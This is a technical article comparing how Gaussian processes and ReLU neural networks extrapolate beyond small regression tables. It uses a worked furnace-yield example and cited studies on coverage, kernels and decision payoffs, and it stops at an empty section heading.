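# Gaussian processes and neural networks on small tables: predictions beyond the data and the decisions they lead to

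## Regression on a small table and what counts as sensible extrapolation

Regression predicts a number, such as the yield of a chemical process, from other numbers, such as the temperature and length of a run. The data form a table with one row per trial, one column per input and a final column for the outcome. Many of these tables are small because each row takes a day in the laboratory, a growing season or a patient's time. The people who run the trials often have to choose input values that nobody has tried, and these may lie outside the range of the table.

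A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, which the observed trials narrow down. A neural network is a single flexible function with many adjustable weights. On a small table, their predictions can be very similar between the trials and very different beyond them. A standard GP's predictions return to a default value and its error bars widen, while a standard ReLU network's predictions continue in a straight line. People who argue about which behaviour is more sensible often mean different things by "extrapolation" and judge "sensible" by different tests.

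Suppose an engineer has run a furnace twice, with a yield of 40 percent at 150 °C and 60 percent at 170 °C. Another run takes a day, and the engineer is wondering whether to try 210 °C. To simplify the arithmetic, we define x as the number of 20-degree steps above 150 °C, and standardise the yields by subtracting their average (50) and dividing by their standard deviation (10), so one unit of outcome is ten percentage points of yield. The table then has inputs 0 and 1 with outcomes −1 and +1, and the untried setting is x = 3.

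The usual starting assumption is

y = f(x) + ε

where f is a fixed but unknown function and ε is noise, a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Two runs at 170 °C would not give exactly the same yield, and that scatter is noise. Not knowing f at 210 °C is a different problem, epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. A single run at 210 °C would remove most of it, while a hundred more runs at 170 °C might barely touch it. Li and Wang (2025), in *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification*, use the term "aleatory" for the irreducible kind and warn that the boundary is ambiguous, even subjective. If humidity causes half the scatter in the furnace, that half counts as noise until somebody adds a humidity column.

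If wrong predictions are penalized by their squared error, the best prediction at an input is the average outcome there, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. When the noise averages zero, that average is f(x), so both models are estimating f(x).

### What each model computes

A GP treats the unknown function as random. By the standard definition, which Broderick, in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, repeats, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Two ingredients fix the process. The prior mean m(x) is the prediction before any data arrive, and software commonly sets it to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, so it encodes how much a trial at one setting reveals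 about another. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance s² is the variance of the function's value at any one input before the GP is fitted to data. The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between the function's values at two inputs falls as the inputs move apart. These two numbers and the noise variance are hyperparameters, which the user chooses or estimates.

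Conditioning on the trials gives another bell curve at each new input x∗, with

mean = m(x∗) + k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k∗

Here y is the list of observed outcomes and m is the list of prior means at the same inputs, so y − m is how far each outcome was from its prior mean. K is the square matrix of kernel values between every pair of tried inputs. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so σ²I adds the noise variance to each trial's own entry in K. k∗ is the column of kernel values between the new input and each tried one, and ᵀ turns it into a row so that the product is a single number. The matrix inverse corrects for overlap between trials. Two trials at nearly the same setting give much the same information, and without the inverse the formula would count it twice.

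In words, the mean is the default plus a weighted sum of the observed departures from it. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the trials. Li and Wang give the same formulas, except that their mean for noisy data does not subtract m from y, which is correct only when the prior mean is zero.

For the furnace, take a prior mean of zero, s² = 1, ℓ = 1 and no noise. The kernel value between the two trials is exp(−½), about 0.61, and the mean works out as

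2.54 × (k(x∗, 1) − k(x∗, 0))

At 160 °C, halfway between the trials, the two kernel values are equal, so the trials' contributions cancel and the prediction is 0, or a yield of 50 percent. The standard deviation is about 0.17, or 1.7 percentage points.

The variance formula does not include the outcomes y, so once the hyperparameters are fixed, the width of the error bar depends only on where the trials were. Two very low yields would have produced the same width. The formula also covers only uncertainty about f, so an interval for the next measured yield needs σ² added to the variance.

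A multilayer network works differently. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, input). Training looks for weights θ that make the squared error on the table small. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, write it as

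L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent starts with random weights. It computes how a small change in each weight would change L, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this until the error stops falling. The result is one function that returns one number for each input, and getting an error bar as well requires an additional method.

For the furnace, L has two terms, one for the miss at x = 0 and one for the miss at x = 1. The value at x = 3 does not enter. Here are two small ReLU networks that both fit the table perfectly:

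f(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 1

f(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) − 1

Both networks predict 0 at the midpoint, as the GP does. At x = 3, the network with one ReLU unit predicts 5, a yield of 100 percent, and the network with two units predicts 1, a yield of 60 percent. Their training error is the same, so it can't be used to choose between them. The kind of function gradient descent finds depends on the starting weights, the training procedure and any penalty on large weights.

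Engelke and colleagues point out that a method that assumes little about f has no information where there are no data, so any guarantee there needs additional assumptions. A GP's assumptions are explicit in its kernel and prior mean, while a network's are implicit in its architecture and training, which makes them harder to inspect.

### Support, hull and box

At least three definitions of extrapolation are in regular use, and they can classify the same prediction differently.

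Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, that is, on inputs that the process behind the training rows could not have produced. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define it as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training rows with non-negative weights. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) uses a box, following a 1988 proposal by Brooks and colleagues, so a new row counts as extrapolation if at least one of its values falls outside the range seen in that column during training. Wu and colleagues remark that the support and hull definitions are "not completely compatible".

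With a single column, the hull and the box are the same interval. For the furnace it runs from 150 to 170 °C, so 210 °C is outside. The support depends on how the two temperatures were chosen. If they were drawn from a normal distribution, the support would include every temperature, but that would not make a prediction at 210 °C any safer. If the dial had only two positions at the time, even 160 °C would be outside the support, despite being in the middle of the hull. Engelke and colleagues note that extrapolation is often necessary inside the support as well, because estimation is hard wherever the sample has few or no points. They describe a view, common in the study of extremes, that defines extrapolation relative to the data at hand.

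With a second column, the hull and the box can differ. Say the engineer also varied the length of the run, and tried 150 °C for one hour, 160 °C for two and 170 °C for three. A run at 170 °C for one hour is inside the box, since both values are within their ranges, but it is outside the hull, because the three trials lie on a line that does not pass through it, and so does every weighted average of them. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives a medical example in which the training set covers patients aged 25 to 60, but its Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is within the range of every column, but the training set has no Hispanic patients near that age.

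The gap widens quickly with more columns. With 50 rows and 20 independent columns, a new row drawn from the same distribution is inside the support by construction. In any one column, the chance that it is neither a new minimum nor a new maximum is 49/51, so the chance that it stays inside the box is (49/51)²⁰, about 45 percent. The hull will contain far fewer such rows. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull as d grows, unless the number of rows exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. That comes to about 26,000 rows for 40 columns and 18 million for 60. The theorem concerns the limit of many columns, so these figures are orders of magnitude at best.

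Their measurements support this. They took numerical features of images from a pretrained network and measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of 50,000 training images from the CIFAR collection. The share was 92 percent with 10 randomly selected features, 21 percent with 20, and zero with 30.

Real tables are less extreme because their columns are correlated, but the hull still excludes many test rows. Yousefzadeh and Cao found 52 percent of test rows outside the training hull in the Adult census table and 54 percent in a table of credit records with 23 columns. In a table of veterans' health records, also with 23 columns, the figure was 15 percent even though the training set had more than 800,000 rows. When a table has more columns than rows, the hull is no use. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) explain in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that the training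 points then lie in a flat slice of the space with zero volume, where a new point will almost never fall.

Barbiero and colleagues tested whether accuracy differs inside and outside the hull, using 109 classification tables of 47 to 44,819 rows. For each test row, they solved a small linear program to look for the averaging weights described above. If no such weights exist, the row is outside the hull. They then scored three classifiers separately on the rows inside and outside, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

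| Classifier | F1 inside the hull | F1 outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three models are less accurate outside the hull, but the difference would rarely change a decision. None of them is a GP or a neural network, and a classifier can still choose the right class when its score is off by an amount that would matter in regression, so the table is only a rough guide here. Still, it suggests that many rows outside the hull are only just outside. Points inside the hull can also be far from any data. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) warns that a hull may contain large empty areas, particularly when there are many columns or the columns are correlated, and a prediction in the middle of one has no nearby trials to support it.

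Some benchmarks use "extrapolation" in yet another sense. *TabularMath* (2026) generates outcomes with computer programs, then trains models on rows with low outcomes and tests them on rows with high ones. On average, 74 percent of the test rows had every input within its training range, and in 6 of the 13 families of tables, all of them did. A model that does badly on this test is failing to predict unusually large outcomes, mostly from inputs within their training ranges. That is useful to know, but the engineer's problem at 210 °C is different because the input itself is outside the training range.

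For a small table, the box is a sensible first check because it takes seconds and shows which column is out of range. The hull also catches missing combinations, but in a wide table it flags nearly every new input. Neither measures distance from the trials, which is probably what matters most. The list k∗ in the GP formulas does, because with a squared-exponential kernel its entries shrink smoothly towards zero as the new input moves away from them. But it measures distance in units of the length-scale, so it is only as reliable as that setting.

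### Error, coverage and payoff

There are also several ways to call a prediction good. Three of them matter for someone choosing a setting.

The most familiar measure of extrapolation is the error of the point prediction. Xu and colleagues define extrapolation error as the expected loss over some distribution of inputs outside the training support. Someone has to choose that distribution, and the choice can determine the result, because a straight line may predict very well one step beyond the data and very badly ten steps beyond.

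Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside a model's stated intervals. Intervals stated at 95 percent should contain about 95 percent of outcomes. For a GP, the usual 95 percent interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Engelke and colleagues show that intervals would have the right coverage if the true quantiles of the outcome were known. In practice a model estimates the quantiles, and the right coverage is no longer guaranteed if the model is wrong or the sample is small.

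Average coverage can also hide failures beyond the data, so coverage there needs to be measured separately. For example, a test set might have 95 rows among the trials and 5 far beyond them. If a model's 95 percent intervals capture all of the 95 and none of the 5, its overall coverage is still exactly the intended 95 percent.

Conformal prediction is hard to use on small tables. It sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out rows, and it loses its guarantee when the permitted miss rate is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out rows. A 95 percent interval needs at least 19 held-out rows, so an engineer with 12 trials has too few.

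Payoff is the true outcome at the setting the decision-maker chooses. It is what the engineer cares about, and it can differ from the other two. Suppose the engineer can stay at 170 °C, where the standardised yield is +1, or move to 210 °C, and chooses the setting with the higher predicted yield. One model predicts 5 at 210 °C and has no interval. The other predicts 0 with a 95 percent interval from about −2 to +2, which is roughly what a GP gives far from its trials.

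| True outcome at 210 °C | Model that predicts 5 | Model that predicts 0, from −2 to +2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | Error 3.5; engineer moves and gets +1.5 | Error 1.5; outcome covered; engineer stays and gets +1 |
| −1.5 | Error 6.5; engineer moves and gets −1.5 | Error 1.5; outcome covered; engineer stays and gets +1 |

In the top row, the model with the much larger error leads to the better choice. Choosing between two options requires only the direction of the gain, which the model predicted correctly despite its error in the size. In the bottom row, following the same model loses the engineer 25 percentage points of yield.

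Small prediction errors can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose two untried settings would give 1.00 and 1.05, and a model predicts 1.03 and 1.02. Each prediction is off by only 0.03, but an engineer who relied on them would choose the worse setting and lose a small amount, 0.05. Good coverage guarantees even less about the choice. An interval from −10 to +10 at every setting would nearly always contain the outcome, but it would give the engineer no reason to prefer one temperature to another.

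The reasoning so far assumes that the next run is the last. If ten days of furnace time remain, the engineer might reasonably try 210 °C despite expecting a poor yield, because the result would show whether to use the other nine days for higher temperatures. The width of the prediction interval is then part of the reason to try a setting, and a model that reports only a point prediction doesn't provide it.

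## The case for Gaussian processes: return to a default and widen the error bars

A GP gives the engineer an interval for 210 °C as well as a prediction, and its formulas show how both behave far from the trials. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. With the usual stationary kernels, including the squared-exponential (also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel), all the entries of k∗ go to zero as x∗ moves away from the trials. In the formula for the mean, k∗ multiplies everything except m(x∗), so the prediction returns to the prior mean. In the formula for the variance, the subtracted term contains k∗ twice, so it also goes to zero and the variance rises to k(x∗, x∗), which for a stationary kernel is the signal variance s².

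The length-scale determines how quickly the prediction returns to the default and the error bar widens. With a squared-exponential kernel, the correlation between the function's values at two inputs is 0.61 when they are one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The error bar approaches its limit faster than the prediction approaches the default, because the variance depends on the square of the correlation. If there is a single noise-free trial and its correlation with the new input is ρ, the mean differs from the default by ρ times as much as that trial's result does, and the variance is s²(1 − ρ²). At two length-scales, the mean keeps 14 percent of the trial's departure from the default, while the variance is at 98 percent of its maximum.

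The furnace model uses a prior mean of zero, s² = 1 and ℓ = 1 as before, with one length-scale equal to 20 degrees, and adds a noise variance of 0.01. Repeated runs at the same temperature would therefore scatter by about one percentage point of yield.

| Temperature | x | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval for f, as a yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 1.5 | 1.38 | 0.40 | 56 to 72 percent |
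| 190 °C | 2 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 47 to 76 percent |
| 210 °C | 3 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 34 to 72 percent |
| 250 °C | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 30 to 70 percent |

By 250 °C, the GP's prediction has returned to the average of the two yields, and its interval is as wide as it would have been before either trial.

### The rise before the return

The better of the two trials gave 60 percent, yet the GP predicts almost 64 percent at 180 °C. Its mean peaks near 181 °C and only then turns down. The reason is in the weights. With this noise variance the mean is

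2.48 × (k(x∗, 1) − k(x∗, 0))

so the good trial pulls the prediction up and the poor trial pulls it down. At 170 °C the two contributions are +2.48 and −1.50. At 180 °C they are +2.19 and −0.80. The poor trial is further away, so its contribution fades faster over those ten degrees, and the sum rises from 0.98 to 1.38.

This kind of overshoot comes from the smoothness that the squared-exponential kernel assumes. The function was rising steeply at the last trial, and a very smooth function can't stop rising at once. A kernel that allows rougher functions may not overshoot. With the exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), and no noise, the prediction beyond the edge depends only on the nearest trial and drops immediately, from 1 at 170 °C to 0.61 at 180 °C and 0.14 at 210 °C. A smooth GP therefore continues the trend for a while past the last trial, and returns to the default only a few length-scales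 out.

These shapes surprise people. In a thread on the Julia programming language forum, *How to understand GP extrapolation shape*, a user fitted a GP to 30 values of log(x) for x between 1 and 2 and plotted it as far as x = 5. The logarithm keeps rising to 1.61, but the fitted curve turned down after 2 and levelled off at zero. The reply pointed out that the user had not specified a mean, so the software used a prior mean of zero. Zero was a particularly poor guess here because it was about the lowest outcome in the table, since log(1) = 0. Subtracting the average outcome first would have raised the default to about 0.39, but the curve would still have turned down.

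### Models that fit equally well and then diverge

The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* calls the method "nearly unbeatable" when the relationship is fairly smooth and the noise fairly low. That praise is for regression in general, whereas the argument for using a Gaussian process beyond the data is mostly about its error bars. Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024) make this argument in *Inference at the data's edge* for social scientists, who often need to predict what would have happened to people or places under a policy they did not get.

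Their argument concerns models that fit the same table about equally well but disagree beyond it, as the two ReLU networks for the furnace do. The usual practice is to choose one model and calculate its error bars as if it were known to be the right one, so the interval leaves out its disagreement with the others. A GP instead keeps a distribution over functions, including those that agree at the trials and diverge beyond them, and the spread of these functions determines the interval.

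They contrast this with two other methods. In ordinary linear regression, the error bar for the fitted line also widens away from the data, but only with distance from the average input. For a given average and spread of the inputs, its width at a particular setting is the same whether there are a dozen trials nearby or none. Kernel regularized least squares is the more telling comparison because, with the same kernel and settings, it gives exactly the same predictions as a GP, yet its error bars shrink beyond the data. Every curve it can fit returns to the average there, so refitting would hardly change the prediction, and the formula for its error bars gives near certainty where there are no observations. Anyone who accepts the GP's point prediction but wants a sensible interval therefore has a reason to prefer the GP.

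To test the claim, Cho and colleagues simulated 1,000 tables of 500 rows, each with a treated and an untreated group. The treatment's true effect was 3 at every value of a background variable X. X ranged from −3 to 1 in the treated group and from −2 to 3 in the untreated group, so estimating the effect at X = 2 requires predicting a treated outcome where there are no treated people. They fitted one model to each group and estimated the effect as the difference between the two predictions. They compared Gaussian processes with linear regression and BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up many small decision trees.

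The GP's 95 percent intervals contained the true effect about 95 percent of the time where the groups overlapped, and more often beyond the overlap. BART's intervals were too wide inside the overlap and too narrow outside it, and linear regression's were too narrow everywhere. The GP's error for the average effect was 76 percent of linear regression's and 89 percent of BART's.

This was an easy test for a GP, because each true function was a sum of ten bumps shaped like a squared-exponential kernel, which is the kind of function the model assumes. The published version used random quadratics instead, to favour the other methods, and a quadratic moves away from any default at an increasing rate. The GP still did best, but its coverage beyond the overlap fell as low as roughly 75 percent, which means its intervals missed about five times as often as they should have. BART's coverage fell below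 50 percent on one side and below 25 percent on the other. For the average effect, linear regression had 55 percent coverage and 1.52 times the GP's error.

A milder kind of extrapolation arises when a rule has a sharp cutoff, such as a scholarship for everyone who scores above some mark. Regression discontinuity estimates the scholarship's effect by comparing people just above the mark with people just below it. It needs one model for each side, and each has to predict at the edge of its data. In simulations with 500 rows of pure noise, the GP's 95 percent intervals covered the true effect 97 to 99 percent of the time, against 91 to 94 percent for rdrobust, standard software that fits polynomials to the observations near the cutoff. The two methods' intervals were about the same length. In a rerun for the published version, rdrobust's coverage was 93 to 96 percent. With 100 rows, the GP's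 error was about half that of rdrobust.

Pure noise has no slope on either side of the cutoff, which suits a model that falls back on the average. But when Cho and colleagues simulated outcomes that did depend on the score, the GP's intervals still contained the true value slightly too often, and rdrobust's slightly too rarely. They also drew 2,000 samples of 200 elections from a table of 13,577 US House elections, and rdrobust's estimates were more scattered than the GP's and occasionally erratic. The GP therefore looks like a good choice at the edge of a small table, even with its simplest settings.

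### Where the default and the ceiling come from

Far from the data, a Gaussian process's prediction depends entirely on its prior mean and signal variance, and modelers commonly set both from the outcomes already in the table. Cho and colleagues, for example, subtract the average outcome, rescale the outcomes to a variance of 1 and fix the signal variance at 1. This is convenient, but it makes predictions far from the data depend on which settings the engineer happened to try.

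Suppose the engineer repeats the 170 °C run ten times and gets a 60 percent yield every time. The average yield in the table rises from 50 to 58 percent, and the standard deviation falls from 10 points to 5.5. With the same rescaling, the 95 percent interval at 250 °C narrows from 30–70 percent to 47–69 percent, although the repeated runs provide no new information about 250 °C. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes may vary more in the region of interest than in the sample, and add that estimating the signal variance from the same sample would have a similar problem. When the trials in a small table are unevenly spread, it is probably better to set the signal variance from knowledge of how much the outcome could plausibly vary.

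### When there is a trend

The main objection is that returning to the average is wrong when the outcome has a trend. If the furnace's yield rose in a straight line, the GP's 95 percent interval would contain the true value at 180 °C but miss it at 190 °C. At 210 °C the interval ends at 2.24, but the true standardised outcome would be 5, almost five standard deviations above the prediction. Setting the signal variance to 1 means assuming that values far above the observed ones are very unlikely, and a steady trend eventually violates that assumption.

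Defenders reply that the user chooses the default. The two common ways to build a trend into a GP give quite different error bars.

One option is to replace the zero prior mean with a trend, such as m(x) = 2x − 1, the line through the two trials. Since y − m is zero at both trials, the GP's prediction follows this line at every temperature. The variance formula does not contain m, so the error bars do not change. The GP now predicts 9 at 250 °C with a standard deviation of 1. This standard deviation omits any uncertainty about the slope, which comes from only two trials, because the calculation treats the line as known.

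The other way is to add a linear kernel, which treats the slope as unknown. The sum of two kernels is a valid kernel, and it describes a function made of two independent parts added together. For the furnace, take

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2) + (x − ½)(x′ − ½)

The second term describes a straight line through the midpoint of the trials. The line's slope has a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 1 per 20-degree step. The term is not stationary and grows as the inputs move away from the midpoint, so k∗ no longer goes to zero. The table gives the mean and standard deviation under each version.

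| Temperature | Straight line | Zero mean | Line as prior mean | Added linear kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 2 | 1.38 ± 0.40 | 2 ± 0.40 | 1.72 ± 0.45 |
| 190 °C | 3 | 1.17 ± 0.74 | 3 ± 0.74 | 2.18 ± 0.96 |
| 210 °C | 5 | 0.31 ± 0.99 | 5 ± 0.99 | 2.90 ± 1.85 |
| 250 °C | 9 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 9 ± 1.00 | 4.98 ± 3.17 |

With the linear kernel, the GP attributes about 55 percent of the observed rise to the trend and nearly all the rest to the smooth local part. Its prediction therefore keeps rising, at about half the slope of the line, and its standard deviation grows without limit. The 95 percent interval at 210 °C runs from −0.73 to 6.54, which includes both the straight-line value of 5 and the old default of 0. This seems a fair account of what can be learned from two trials, but the interval corresponds to yields of 43 to 115 percent, which is not much use to the engineer and includes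 impossible yields above 100 percent.

Above 210 °C, the straight line predicts yields of more than 100 percent, which is impossible, so the trend must end by then. A default that rises and then levels off would make more sense.

Other kernels can encode other structure, such as cycles. A periodic kernel takes its maximum value whenever two inputs are a whole number of periods apart, so with a one-year period, data from one January inform the forecast for every later January. Multiplying it by a squared-exponential kernel lets the cycle change gradually, but the product then falls toward zero as the inputs get farther apart. The forecast of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook uses sums and products of kernels, with separate kernels for the long-term rise, the yearly cycle and shorter irregularities.

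### Structured kernels on real time series

Cho and colleagues use a sum of squared-exponential, periodic and linear kernels for interrupted time series. These studies examine an event that affected everyone at once, so researchers have no untreated group and must compare the outcome with a forecast from earlier data. Their example is *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 Supreme Court decision that struck down Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban. They trained a GP on seven years of monthly background checks for handgun purchases and compared its forecast with the checks after the decision.

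In D.C. the checks rose far above the forecast. In Vermont, where the ruling changed little in practice, many later observations were above the interval when the kernel had a linear component, but nearly all were inside it when the component was quadratic. Seven years of earlier data were not enough to determine which component was right, so anyone who claims an effect in Vermont has to use information from outside the table to argue that quadratic growth was implausible. A GP at least makes it easy to see that the conclusion depends on the kernel.

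Cho, one of the three, later gave this approach a theoretical basis and tested it more broadly in *Let Time Tell* (2026). The theory explains why the linear kernel matters so much. Each kernel defines a norm, which measures how complex a function is. If the data have no noise, the GP's standard deviation at a new input equals the largest error its prediction can make for any function with a norm of at most 1, and no other method that uses the same data can guarantee a smaller maximum error for these functions. This result does not assume that the true function is random.

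The guarantee requires the true function to be in the set. With a squared-exponential kernel alone, the norm needed to follow a trend grows with the length of the series. For the handgun data, Cho calculates that a trend needs a norm of 3.52 with that kernel and 0.96 with the three-part sum. So with the squared-exponential kernel alone, ignoring noise, the guarantee would hold only for an interval about three and a half times as wide.

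The test compared the GP with three other methods on simulated monthly series of 12 to 120 months, followed by a 12-month forecast, with 500 repetitions at each length. Segmented regression fits a straight trend and a yearly cycle, C-ARIMA adapts a standard forecasting model to causal questions, and CausalImpact is a Bayesian time-series model. The GP's 95 percent intervals had coverage of at least 95 percent in all three kinds of series, even with the shortest histories. Coverage was well below 95 percent for segmented regression, close to it for C-ARIMA except with short histories, and dipped at intermediate lengths for CausalImpact. The methods differed less in the accuracy of their point forecasts.

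Two of the three kinds of series had trends that slowed down or levelled off, and the third came from a kernel-based model. None was designed to accelerate, which is what caused trouble with the random quadratics. The result supports using the three-part kernel for seasonal series with gentle trends, but little else.

On the real data, Cho also pretended that the ruling had come earlier and forecast one month ahead, when the true effect was zero. Segmented regression produced false positives in 58 to 67 percent of these months, and the GP produced none. Very wide intervals would also avoid false positives, but the GP's were narrow enough to detect the change in D.C., estimated at 15.1 additional checks per 100,000 people over four months (95 percent interval 13.0 to 17.3).

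### A default that levels off

The clearest example of a structured prior mean uses a table with only five rows. Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, wanted to help medical researchers decide whether collecting more images would be worth the cost. Their GP predicts a classifier's accuracy from a single input, the number of training images. They measure accuracy by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The five rows are for 60, 94, 147, 230 and 360 images, and the GP is used to predict accuracy for up to 20,000 images, more than 50 times the largest size in the table.

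A GP with a constant mean would predict that a classifier with 20,000 images is about as good as an average one from the pilot study. Harvey and colleagues use a power law instead:

m(x) = (1 − ε) − θ₁ x^θ₂

Here θ₁ is positive and θ₂ lies between −1 and 0, so the subtracted term shrinks as x grows and accuracy rises towards a limit of 1 − ε. These parameters are fitted to the five rows, with a prior range for the limit that experts can inform. The squared-exponential kernel is applied to the logarithm of x. With a length-scale of 1 in log x, the correlation between 360 images and 20,000 is about 0.0003. At 20,000 images the GP has therefore returned to its default, as any GP with a stationary kernel does far from the data, but the default is now a rising curve.

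They compared this with an arctangent curve, which also rises towards a limit and had done well in earlier work. They also placed prior distributions on the hyperparameters to keep the intervals from being too narrow, and tried the power law without these priors. Seven tasks had enough data to measure coverage at 20,000 images, using 100 repetitions and a target of 95 percent. Three of these tasks are diagnoses from chest X-rays, and four are recognising standard views in heart ultrasound.

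| Task | Power law | Power law without priors | Arctangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (X-ray) | 100.0 | 55.4 | 99.7 |
| Effusion (X-ray) | 48.9 | 0.0 | 39.6 |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 100.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Parasternal long-axis view | 100.0 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Parasternal short-axis view | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Apical four-chamber view | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.7 |
| Apical two-chamber view | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.2 |

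With the power law and the priors, the intervals contained the measured accuracy essentially every time on six of the seven tasks. That is better than missing it, but 95 percent intervals should miss occasionally, and Harvey and colleagues say theirs are too wide. On the seventh task, effusion, the intervals missed about half the time. The point predictions were roughly as good as those of an ordinary power-law fit. On seven of nine long-range tasks, the GP's error was either clearly smaller than that fit's or within 0.04 of it, so the gain from using a GP is mainly the interval.

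The arctangent results show how badly predictions can fail when the assumed structure is wrong. The curve levels off too early, changing little after about 5,000 images, and its intervals were too narrow to make up for the error. On infiltration, the GP gave an average probability of 1.1 percent to the range within 0.01 of the true accuracy. A uniform guess between the lowest pilot accuracy and the highest plausible accuracy gave that range 4.6 percent.

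One safeguard is to hold out the trials nearest the edge of the data and check which structure predicts them best. Cho recommends such a check but warns that a good result one step ahead does not guarantee good longer forecasts. The ultrasound data support this warning. Between 360 and 720 images, the arctangent and the power law did about equally well on most tasks, but on the apical two-chamber view the arctangent did much better. It gave the range around the true accuracy an average probability of 61 percent, compared with 18 percent for the power law. A researcher who relied on that check would have chosen the arctangent, but at 20,000 images its 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy in only 0.2 percent of cases.

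## The case for neural networks: continue the trend at the edge of the data

A ReLU network continues a trend beyond the data automatically, because its predictions extend in a straight line, whereas a GP does so only if the user builds a trend into the model. People who prefer networks for extrapolation argue that continuing the trend at the edge of the data is usually a better guess than returning to the average of the table.

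The straight line comes from how the network computes. With one input, each unit in the first layer outputs max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of x = −b/w and slopes on the other. The next layer adds up these functions, and the sum is also made of straight pieces. Applying max(0, input) to that sum can add kinks where it crosses zero, but the pieces between kinks stay straight. A network with finitely many units has finitely many kinks, so beyond the last one its output is exactly a straight line. For many inputs, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that the output of a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width approaches a linear function along every direction. The slope can differ from one direction to another.

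We can't tell from this argument where the last kink is. It could be at 180 °C or at 1,800 °C. Training doesn't control every kink. If a first-layer unit outputs zero at every trial, a small change in its weights has no effect on the error, so gradient descent leaves those weights at their random starting values, and the unit's kink may lie well beyond the data.

### How soon the predictions become straight

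In 2020 Xu and colleagues proved a more useful result, about what a network does after training. They assume a two-layer ReLU network that is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and learns by gradient descent on the squared error in infinitesimally small steps. In this limit, training gives the same predictions as kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Take any direction v from the origin, the point where every input is zero, and move a distance proportional to t along it. For any further step h > 0, as t grows,

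[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β

where β is a constant slope for that direction. The difference between the two sides shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), so going ten times as far out cuts the bound on it to a tenth.

The origin matters because ReLU units satisfy max(0, 2a) = 2 max(0, a). If a network had no added constants, doubling its input would double its output, and its predictions would follow a straight line in every direction from the origin. The constants break this proportionality, but they stay the same size while the input grows, so their effect on the slope fades. Wu and colleagues extended the linear result to networks with more layers.

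Xu and colleagues also measured how soon the predictions of ordinary networks become linear outside the training data. They trained networks of two or four layers on four kinds of noise-free function: quadratics, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values. Each training set had 20,000 rows and one, two or eight inputs. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded about 100 predictions along each from the edge of the training region outwards, and fitted a straight line to each set. The line explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the predictions (an R² above 0.99) in more than 96 percent of cases. A straight line fitted to x² over such a stretch would have an R² of about 0.95.

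The networks' predictions were nearly straight almost from the edge of the data, so they failed to continue the quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they continued the sums of absolute values, which are straight along every direction from the origin. On a table of 20 rows, the predictions would presumably be just as straight, but the network would have much less information about the slope at the edge.

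If the true relation is linear, whether the network recovers it depends on where the training inputs are. In the same idealised setting, Xu and colleagues prove that two rows per column are enough for exact recovery if each pair lies at equal distances on either side of the origin and the pairs lie along perpendicular directions. With randomly drawn rows, the network converges to the true line as the table grows if the inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were small under this condition and much larger when they held one input constant or kept some inputs positive. An engineer who enters raw temperatures breaks the condition, because every temperature is positive. Subtracting the average first puts trials on both sides of zero.

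A network can also continue a relation with corners, if the data include all of them. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the absolute value of x, which a ReLU network continues with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also made of straight pieces, but a network trained on three teeth will not produce the other forty-seven.

### The furnace at 210 °C

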